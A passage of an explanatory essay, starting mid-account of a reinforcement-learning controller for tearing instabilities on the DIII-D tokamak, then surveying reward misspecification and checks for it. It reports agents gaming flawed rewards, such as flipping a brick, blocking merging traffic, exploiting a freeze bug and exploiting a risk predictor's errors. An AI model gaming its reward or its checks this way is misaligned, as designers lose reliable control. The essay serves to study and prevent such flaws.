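A fourth discharge tested a controller with 1.8 megawatts of additional radio-frequency heating. After 3.1 seconds, the machine lost control of the plasma current for reasons unrelated to the learned controller. The predicted risk jumped above the threshold, and the controller quickly lowered it, but the plasma later disrupted because the current was too low. Every other discharge under the learned controller avoided disruption, except the one with k = 0.2. Earlier in the session, all but one of the discharges without that controller had disrupted.

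### A test on 1,000 recorded plasmas

Seo and colleagues also gave the controller 1,000 plasma states drawn at random from past experiments of all kinds. When T was above 0.5, the controller's action reduced the predicted risk in 98.6% of cases. When T was below 0.5, its action raised the predicted pressure in 90.7% of cases.

These figures show that DDPG learned the rewarded behavior across a wide range of conditions. They reflect only the direction of the change, so a fall in risk from 0.90 to 0.89 counts as a success. Some of the remaining 9.3% may also be correct decisions, since pressure in a state just below the threshold may not be able to rise without crossing it. The test uses predicted responses, so it cannot reveal errors in the predictions.

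### One discharge per threshold

Chance plays a large part in tearing. Bardoczi, Richner and colleagues (2024), in *The root cause of disruptive NTMs and paths to stable operation*, analysed 144 DIII-D discharges under ITER-like conditions. The instabilities began at random times, with a roughly constant chance per second, like radioactive decay. A small magnetic disturbance has to start the island, and these disturbances occur irregularly.

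If the threshold made no difference and every discharge had a one-in-three chance of tearing, exactly one of the three would tear 44% of the time. We therefore can't rank the thresholds or find the best one from the outcomes alone.

Seo and colleagues argue that each discharge provides more evidence than usual because it contains many control decisions. This is a good argument for the claim that the controllers behaved differently, which the records of power, pressure and predicted risk show throughout each discharge. It is less convincing for disruptions, since each plasma can disrupt only once. The team also did not alternate between controllers, so changes in the machine during the day could have contributed to the differences from earlier discharges in the session.

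Timing may also have contributed to the late failure with k = 0.2. *The onset distribution of rotating m, n = 2, 1 tearing modes*, an analysis of more than 13,000 discharges, found that plasmas with a low edge safety factor become more prone to tearing as the discharge goes on. Bardoczi and colleagues did not find this trend in their smaller set of discharges.

### A predicted risk is not a probability

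The risk T comes from a network in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*, which Seo, Conlin and colleagues trained on 8,505 earlier discharges. Given one unstable and one stable moment, it assigns the higher risk to the unstable one about 91% of the time. It also distinguished between two discharges with almost identical settings, only one of which developed a tearing instability. However, it can identify a vulnerable plasma but cannot predict when a disturbance will come, so in another discharge it predicted a risk close to 1 for more than a second before any tearing occurred.

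A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to less than a 50% chance of tearing. Seo and colleagues trained their preferred version of the network on equal numbers of stable and unstable moments, which inflates the scores because unstable moments are much rarer in the data. If 1% of real moments were unstable and the network were otherwise perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.5 would mean a risk of 1%, and scores of 0.2 and 0.7 would mean 0.25% and 2.3%. An engineer therefore can't derive the threshold k from an acceptable rate of disruptions without first calibrating the network.

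Sensor errors also make it less certain whether the predicted risk is above the threshold. Changing the measured electron density by 10% shifted the predicted risk by about 20% on average, and the same change in electron temperature shifted it by about 10%. If these are relative changes, a 10% density error alone could move a prediction of 0.45 to anywhere from 0.36 to 0.54, a range that includes the threshold of 0.5.

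The network also estimated the risk in the finished discharges, so the statement that the risk stayed below 0.5 depends on the same predictions that the actor had learned to keep low. An actor may find actions that look safe only because the network is wrong about them, much as it can exploit errors in a critic. The magnetic measurements showed no tearing in the discharge with k = 0.5, which is independent evidence that the plasma was stable.

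### Training that looked 25 milliseconds ahead

At each training step, the program drew plasma profiles at random from past experiments, let the actor choose an action, and scored the plasma state predicted for 25 milliseconds later. If every step starts from a new random draw, the action has no effect on the next state. The future part of Q is then the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, whatever the discount factor.

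This makes the penalty easy to learn, because it immediately follows the action that caused it. The critic does not have to carry it back through many steps, and discounting does not weaken it. This is partly why losing about two points can be enough here, while the cart-pole may need a penalty in the hundreds. Random draws also expose the actor to a wide variety of plasmas.

The drawback is that the reward ignores anything that happens later. The controller with k = 0.7 may illustrate this. It earned more reward at each step by raising the pressure early, but the plasma then moved into a riskier state and did not return. Seo and colleagues write that their controller plans for the longer term, unlike an earlier one that reacted only to the current risk. Their controller anticipates the effect of its next action, but it looks only 25 milliseconds ahead. That is about as long as the plasma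 holds its energy, and a discharge lasts several seconds. Training on simulated sequences could teach an actor to avoid riskier states like this one, but prediction errors would accumulate over each sequence.

### Follow-up experiments in 2025 and 2026

The published follow-ups use other methods and do not repeat the threshold comparison. In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, Rothstein, Seo and colleagues describe a second controller, which steers microwave heating. When the predicted risk is high, it aims the microwaves at the q = 2 surface, where they drive a current that suppresses islands. Otherwise, it uses them to improve the plasma's performance.

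This controller applies simple rules to the predicted risk instead of learning from a reward. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) gives an example in which the first microwave source switches to suppression at a predicted probability of 10% and the second at 20%. An operator can change these thresholds directly, while changing k in the DDPG reward requires training a new actor.

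The results are promising, but they come from few discharges. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that an uncontrolled discharge tore after 2.7 seconds, while steering the microwaves prevented tearing under the same conditions. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Capone and colleagues, 2025) covers eight discharges from the same session, with an algorithm choosing where to aim the microwaves. Four avoided tearing, whereas 47 of 61 similar past discharges tore. At the historical success rate, at least four of eight discharges would avoid tearing about 9% of the time, and Sonker and colleagues say that the sample is too small for statistical significance. Farre-Kaga and colleagues also count discharges 199605 and 199606 as successes, but Sonker and colleagues count both as failures.

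Sonker and colleagues object to the DDPG approach because it lowers beam power to avoid tearing, which reduces the reactor's energy output. Rothstein and colleagues in effect reply that the DDPG controller sustained its pressure with less beam power than the reference discharge used. Both points can be true because a controller may heat more efficiently overall and still have to lower the pressure when the risk of tearing rises.

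DIII-D still has limits like the one that made the cautious controller fail. The control software described in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* restricts every command to a minimum and maximum, including those from a newer reinforcement learning controller for plasma pressure. It also sends no command when two controllers conflict or a required measurement fails, although its designers acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. If a simulator leaves out these rules, an actor trained in it can learn to rely on commands that the machine will not carry out. The available commands may also change as equipment wears out, and *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) describes work on controllers that tolerate such faults.

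*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses a fixed penalty. Its controller, trained in simulation, earns up to 1 point per step for accurately controlling the plasma's stored energy and edge safety factor. A failed step scores −1. The 2-point difference between a perfect step and a failed one is close to the drop at the threshold in the DIII-D reward.

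Another approach is to control a physical cause of tearing directly. Bardoczi and colleagues found that most of the instabilities in their ITER-like discharges began when the plasma at the q = 1 and q = 2 surfaces rotated at nearly the same speed. The DDPG controller could observe rotation but could not directly change it, because the experiment limited the beams' twisting force. *Avoiding m/n=2/1 neoclassical tearing modes* presents a conventional feedback controller that adjusts gas flow to keep the difference in rotation above 0.8 kilohertz. Its threshold is a measurable physical quantity instead of a network's risk score, but the controller's published results come from offline development, not experiments on the reactor.

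## How are reward terms misspecified, and which checks reveal it?

A reward is misspecified when the policy that maximizes it differs from the one the designer wants. Its terms may have the wrong weights, a term may measure a stand-in for the real aim, or the formula may leave out something that matters. A designer can catch many of these errors before training by scoring a few imagined runs by hand. Others appear only in trained controllers, and some only after a larger network or longer training has made the controller better at raising its score.

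A reward can also be misspecified because the designer misunderstands the machine. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified if the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations, and lists wrong beliefs about the agent among the causes. The fusion controller trained without the reactor's lower limit on beam power may be an example, since its reward suited a machine that could always reduce its heating.

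### Wrong weights

A weight means little on its own because its effect also depends on the size of the quantity it multiplies. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a motorway driving policy with a double deep Q-network, which picks from a short list of actions instead of a continuous range. They set five weights by trial and error: 20 for a collision, 1 for closeness to other cars in the same lane, 0.5 for deviating from the desired speed, and 0.01 each for acceleration and lane changes. They warn that too small a weight on speed could make the car stand still.

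The five weights alone don't show whether a crash scores worse than a long wait in traffic. The collision weight is 40 times the speed weight, but the formula squares the deviation from the desired speed. If speeds are in metres per second, a car travelling 6.5 below its desired speed loses 0.5 × 6.5², or about 21 points, per step. It loses the same amount at the distance where the formula starts to count a collision, with 20 points for the collision and 1 for closeness. It would lose more in a full crash, because the closeness penalty grows exponentially at shorter distances. But a stopped car with a desired speed of 20 metres per second loses 200 points per step.

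### A stand-in for lifting a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, using a version of DDPG that spreads data collection and training over several computers. When the arm earned reward only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never produced one, so they added rewards for partial progress. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 points per step when its fingers are close to the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

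During the design of these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over because the grasping reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face (Irpan, 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*). If the arm tips a 6-centimetre-long brick onto its end, the centre of that face is 3 centimetres above the table, although the brick has never left it. The height of the brick's lowest corner would have been a better measure, since it stays at zero as long as any part of the brick touches the table.

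Popov and colleagues report two more failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that earned the grasping reward but made stacking impossible. In the other, it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This can happen because, under the published weights, holding the brick earns a guaranteed 0.25 points per step. If a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards, trying to stack has a higher expected reward than holding only when it succeeds more than one time in four, and an arm that is still learning rarely does that well.

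The arm learned the full task with added rewards that rise smoothly as the fingers approach the brick and as the held brick approaches its place on the stack. After training, it stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. It also learned the task without any stand-in rewards, within a million steps, when episodes started from states along successful runs and only the finished stack was rewarded.

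### A missing term for posture

The half-cheetah, used in many DDPG tests, is a simulated two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. In one version, from *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022), the reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared actions, and an episode always lasts 1,000 steps. Neither reward term depends on posture, so a cheetah sliding on its back earns as much as one running on its feet at the same speed and with the same effort.

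Irpan shows a cheetah that learned to travel on its back. It was trained with NAF (normalised advantage functions), which Popov and colleagues describe as a variant of DDPG whose critic is quadratic in the action. Irpan guesses that the cheetah first fell forwards during random exploration, which earned more than standing still, and that a burst of force then produced a backflip, which earned a little more. Learning to move on its back would then have been easier than learning to get up and run.

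Irpan calls this a poor local optimum rather than *reward hacking*, which usually means behaviour that exploits the reward to earn more than the intended solution. To tell the two apart, a designer can score an upright run with the same reward formula. If the upright run earns more, training got stuck in a local optimum, and better exploration may help. If it earns less, even perfect training would produce a cheetah on its back, and the reward needs a term for posture.

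Other work suggests that a missing posture term can matter even without training. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) used a planner that simulates many random action sequences and favours those that score best. It reports that the cheetah tended to turn upside down as it sped up, so the designers gave tilt more weight and ended the run when the tilt passed 90 degrees. The cheetah reward in *FlowOpt Policy* (November 2026) still subtracts points for flipping and for a low torso, as well as for effort. That paper's planners look only one second ahead, which may make such terms more necessary, since a fall can raise speed at first but prevent running later.

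Adding a reward term can create a new loophole. Irpan recounts a second-hand story about a simulated hand that was rewarded for how far a nail had gone in. The hand punched the nail. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. *FastTD3* provides a better documented example of a fix with a side effect. Its stronger penalties made the humanoid too slow under PPO.

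### What happens as agents grow more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined a true reward and one or more deliberately flawed versions for each of four simulated tasks. They trained agents on the flawed versions and scored the agents on the true reward. They used PPO for traffic control and pandemic policy, SAC for insulin dosing and IMPALA for the Atari game River Raid, but did not test DDPG.

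| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the true score fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for illness too small | No | No |
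| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| River Raid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Wrong weights lowered the true score in one of four cases, while proxies and missing terms lowered it in four of five. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because even an underweighted term pushes the policy in the right direction, which a missing term cannot do.

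The traffic task shows how a reasonable proxy reward fails. The agent controls some of the cars on a motorway, including one that has to merge from a slip road. The goal is a short average commute, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second. If the merging car joins at 25, the others slow to 28, and the average speed over all 21 cars is 27.9. If it stops on the slip road, the others stay at 30 and the average is 28.6. The agent therefore earns a higher reward by blocking the slip road, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

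Agents with small networks merged anyway and slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars, which raised average speed but sharply increased the average commute time. Tests on only the small networks would have missed this change. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions, and they found four when they varied the number of network weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

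Two other ways of making agents more capable also lowered the true score. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered it while the flawed score stayed about the same. Giving the pandemic agent better information through more infection testing lowered it slightly. These results are weaker evidence than those for network size, partly because the flawed score did not clearly rise.

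The insulin task is less clear-cut. The controller trained on a medical measure of risk, and larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed the patient's true aim was to minimize expected cost, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. An extra 10 units a day would therefore cost $1,168 a year and pay for themselves only if they prevented at least 0.87 visits a year. By this measure, the larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall.

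A patient who can afford the insulin would probably prefer the larger network, because it reduced the health risk. The cost measure also leaves out harm from episodes that do not lead to a hospital visit. A reward that is misspecified for one patient may be right for another, so a designer must decide whose goal it should represent before testing whether it does.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

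Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in this table is flawed, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Question to ask | What they found |
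|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a method instead of an outcome? | Clearly in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | In 7 of 9 rewards, a crash scored higher than staying parked |
| What risk of a crash does it accept? | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but a racing car kept to the middle of the track |
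| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is their example |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count; collision and repair costs are their example |
| Did the designers tune it until the agent behaved well? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 gave the reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions in full |

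Rewarding a method instead of an outcome is a form of *shaping*, the addition of rewards that guide learning. Some of the papers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalised it for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the eight closely examined papers that clearly used shaping, none separated the shaping rewards from the true aim.

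Knox and colleagues recommend shaping methods that provably leave the best policies unchanged. The best-known method gives every state a score Φ(s), such as a measure of closeness to the goal, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. If Φ is zero once the episode has ended, these additions cancel over the episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. The method also prevents a common failure in which an agent earns reward by driving in circles. If a car earns 2 points for getting 20 metres closer to its goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect 2 points on every lap. With the formula above and no discounting, it loses those 2 points on the way back.

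Double counting gives one part of the task too much weight. If a reward has separate penalties for collisions and repairs, it penalizes damage to the car itself twice but harm to a pedestrian only once. Knox and colleagues suggest dividing collisions into harm to people, harm to other objects and repair costs, so that repairs are counted only once.

Tuning a reward by trial and error may overfit it to one algorithm and training length. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. Results from Pan and colleagues suggest that it is risky to leave this extra training unchecked. The tuned reward also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one used for tuning.

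### At what crash risk does driving pay?

The risk check compares a gamble with a safe alternative. Suppose that a completed trip earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000 and staying parked earns 0. If q is the probability of a crash, driving has a higher expected score than parking when

100(1 − q) − 1,000q > 0

This holds for any q below 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Even with a penalty ten times as large as the reward, driving is worthwhile for a car that crashes on one trip in 12. The break-even point is one crash for every ten completed trips, or one every 105 kilometres if trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway.

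Avoiding a crash still saves the trained car 1,100 points, so it may crash less often than that. The low penalty matters when safety conflicts with another goal. If a risky overtaking manoeuvre saves time worth 5 points, it increases the expected reward as long as it raises the probability of a crash by less than about 0.45 percentage points. If the designer would never accept that trade, the reward is misspecified.

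The strictest of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test still favoured driving over not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. One of the nine came from a racing video game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, but even if their true crash rate were hundreds of times higher, the strictest reward would still favour driving for a car that crashed more often than they do.

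A designer can calculate the crash penalty from an acceptable crash rate. Suppose each 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, and driving should score higher than staying parked only if the car crashes less than once per million kilometres. The penalty must then be about 10 million points. Such a penalty would dominate the update to DDPG's critic whenever a batch included a crash. It could also stop the car from learning to drive, because a learner that still crashes once in 1,000 trips would lose an average of about 9,900 points per trip and would score higher by staying parked.

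Knox and colleagues respond to this objection that the true reward should reflect the real tolerance for risk, whatever the current policy can do. To help the car learn, a designer can start with a good driving policy, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as driving improves. For DDPG, a safety limit outside the reward may be more practical than a penalty of 10 million, but the calculation is still useful for choosing the limit.

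Knox and colleagues calculate the break-even crash risk without discounting, because they want to know what the designer has asked for, but DDPG maximises the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, completing a 200-step trip is worth 13.4 points at the start, and crashing after 100 steps is worth −366. Discounting lowers the break-even risk from 9.1% to 3.5%, because the crash comes sooner than the reward for arriving. With discounting, an effort charge of 0.16 points per step would also make staying parked better than driving, even with no risk of a crash, although the undiscounted score for driving would still be 68. The calculation is therefore worth doing both with and without discounting.

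### Ranking runs before training

Comparing the parked car with the crash is the simplest case of a general test. The designer ranks several possible runs from best to worst, then calculates the total reward each would earn. If the rewards put the runs in a different order, the reward function needs revising, however well the algorithm might train.

For example, suppose that a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and loses 0.5 points per second. A crash ends the episode. The trip is 1 kilometre long and normally takes 100 seconds. These are the scores with two different crash penalties, with the runs in the order the designer prefers:

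| Run | Score, crash penalty 40 | Score, crash penalty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives without incident | 50 | 50 |
| Arrives after waiting 30 seconds for a pedestrian | 35 | 35 |
| Stays parked for 100 seconds | −50 | −50 |
| Crashes just before arriving | 10 | −100 |
| Crashes halfway | −15 | −125 |

With a penalty of 40, both crashes score higher than staying parked. A penalty of 150 ranks all five runs correctly, but only if the episode ends after 100 seconds. If it can last 300 seconds, a parked car loses 150 points and both crashes score higher again, because crashing avoids further losses, as it did on the cart-pole. The test therefore has to include the time limit and the conditions that end an episode. Most of the driving papers did not report these in full.

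The list should include strange runs, such as driving in circles, braking constantly or stopping just short of the goal, as well as obvious ones. Once a controller has been trained, the designer can add runs from its own behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run with an undesirable habit, changing it as little as possible to remove the habit, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected version scores higher, the fault more likely lies in training, as Irpan believes it did with the cheetah.

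### Changing one weight and logging every term

Changing one reward weight at a time makes it easier to tell which weight altered the behaviour, and it takes fewer runs than testing every combination. Five weights with three values each give 243 combinations, but only 11 settings if each weight is varied alone from a common starting point. With five random seeds per setting, that is 55 training runs instead of 1,215. Several seeds are needed because two DDPG runs with identical weights can differ by more than the effect of changing a weight.

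This method can miss faults that involve more than one weight. In the driving example with a limit of 300 seconds, raising the crash penalty from 40 to 150 does not rank the parked car above both crashes, and neither does lowering the time charge from 0.5 to 0.2 points per second. Making both changes does, because the parked car then loses 60 points, while the crashes lose 70 and 110. A designer who tried each change separately might wrongly conclude that neither weight needed changing.

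Logging each term separately makes some of these tests possible without training. Suppose one recorded run earned 100 points for progress and had 20 units of hard acceleration, while a rougher one earned 110 points and had 60 units. If w is the penalty per unit, their scores are 100 − 20w and 110 − 60w. The smoother run scores higher when w exceeds 0.25, a threshold that can't be calculated from the total scores alone.

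A total score can also hide failures. Two controllers might both score −400, one because it balances slowly and the other because it balances quickly but sometimes crashes, with a penalty of 100. A separate crash count, independent of the penalty, would distinguish them. The count should not depend on the penalty because lowering the penalty can improve the score even if crashes become more frequent.

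Watching the controller is still necessary even when the numbers are reported separately. Henderson and colleagues found that a simulated swimmer could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. In their tests, PPO averaged 107 on this task and DDPG averaged 31, so a learning curve that reached 130 would have looked like success. They recommend showing the learned behaviour as well as the return.

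### Fourteen experts design a driving reward

A reward can pass every test on familiar roads and fail on a new one. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) tested a way to find such roads early. They asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The experts had ten minutes to learn the reward's terms, which covered speed, control effort, lane position and distance from other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. They then designed rewards over four rounds, with new traffic situations to consider.

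He and Dragan compared three ways of choosing those situations: at random, by how crowded they were, or with an algorithm that searches for the most informative one. The algorithm treats the expert's reward as evidence of what the expert wants, not as a complete statement of it. It keeps many sets of weights that could explain the expert's choices so far, then searches for a situation in which the expert's next answer should rule out as many of these sets as possible. The sets tend to lead to different driving in that situation.

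He and Dragan judged the results by counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. They kept these counts out of the reward, partly because a violation is sometimes justified. Rewards designed with the algorithm's help led to the fewest violations in new situations. Crowded roads were less revealing, probably because earlier revisions of the reward had already fixed the problems that crowding caused. In one case, the algorithm picked a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

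The violation counts also missed some failures. In several of the situations that the experts judged worst, the car broke none of the seven rules but only narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating also broke no rule. Logging violations is useful for comparing rewards, but a log with no violations does not show that the car drives well.

This was a small study, and its car used a planner that could compute a new route for each set of weights. With 100 sets of weights and 100 candidate situations, the algorithm solves 10,000 planning problems per round. DDPG normally needs a new training run for each set of weights, and He and Dragan acknowledge that combining their method efficiently with reinforcement learning is an open problem. A designer using DDPG could still apply the idea on a small scale by training one controller on each of two plausible sets of weights and looking for situations in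 which the controllers behave differently.

### Can a flawed reward still train a good controller?

A flawed reward can still produce good behaviour. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, four of the nine flawed rewards did not lower the true score as networks grew. In River Raid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting fired less but flew further and collected points for the checkpoints they passed, so getting better at the flawed aim also raised their true score. Even there, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

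A flaw in the reward is harmless if it leaves the best policy unchanged. Reward scaling and shaping that cancels over an episode are both harmless in this sense. Small errors in weights may also change the best policy very little. For example, the heat pump's energy use hardly varied over a wide range of comfort penalties. In such cases, a stronger algorithm should not make the behaviour worse.

In other cases, a flawed reward works only because the agent has not yet found the policy that exploits it. In the traffic task, small neural networks merged successfully with the same reward that led larger ones to block the slip road. Longer training can also expose a flaw. The table lists the weak penalty for jerky movement in River Raid as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true score. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer with what appears to be the same flaw,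 its true score rose at first and then fell. A good result therefore supports the reward only for a similar network, training time and range of actions.

A positive correlation between the flawed and true rewards is weak evidence that the flawed reward is safe to optimize. The two were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where the true score fell. The correlation covers only the runs an agent has already produced, and a more capable agent can produce runs outside that range. Pairs with very high correlations avoided the problem, and the pair with a negative correlation was affected most, so a low correlation is at least a useful warning.

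Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change automatically by comparing a new agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. They tested several detectors on five sets of traffic and pandemic agents, measuring how often each detector gave a bad agent a higher alarm score than a good one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The best results were close to 90%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one set. The detectors compared action probabilities, which DDPG's deterministic actor does not have. An engineer could instead compare the forces the two controllers apply in the same states, though a large difference might also mean that the new controller had found a better way to do the task.
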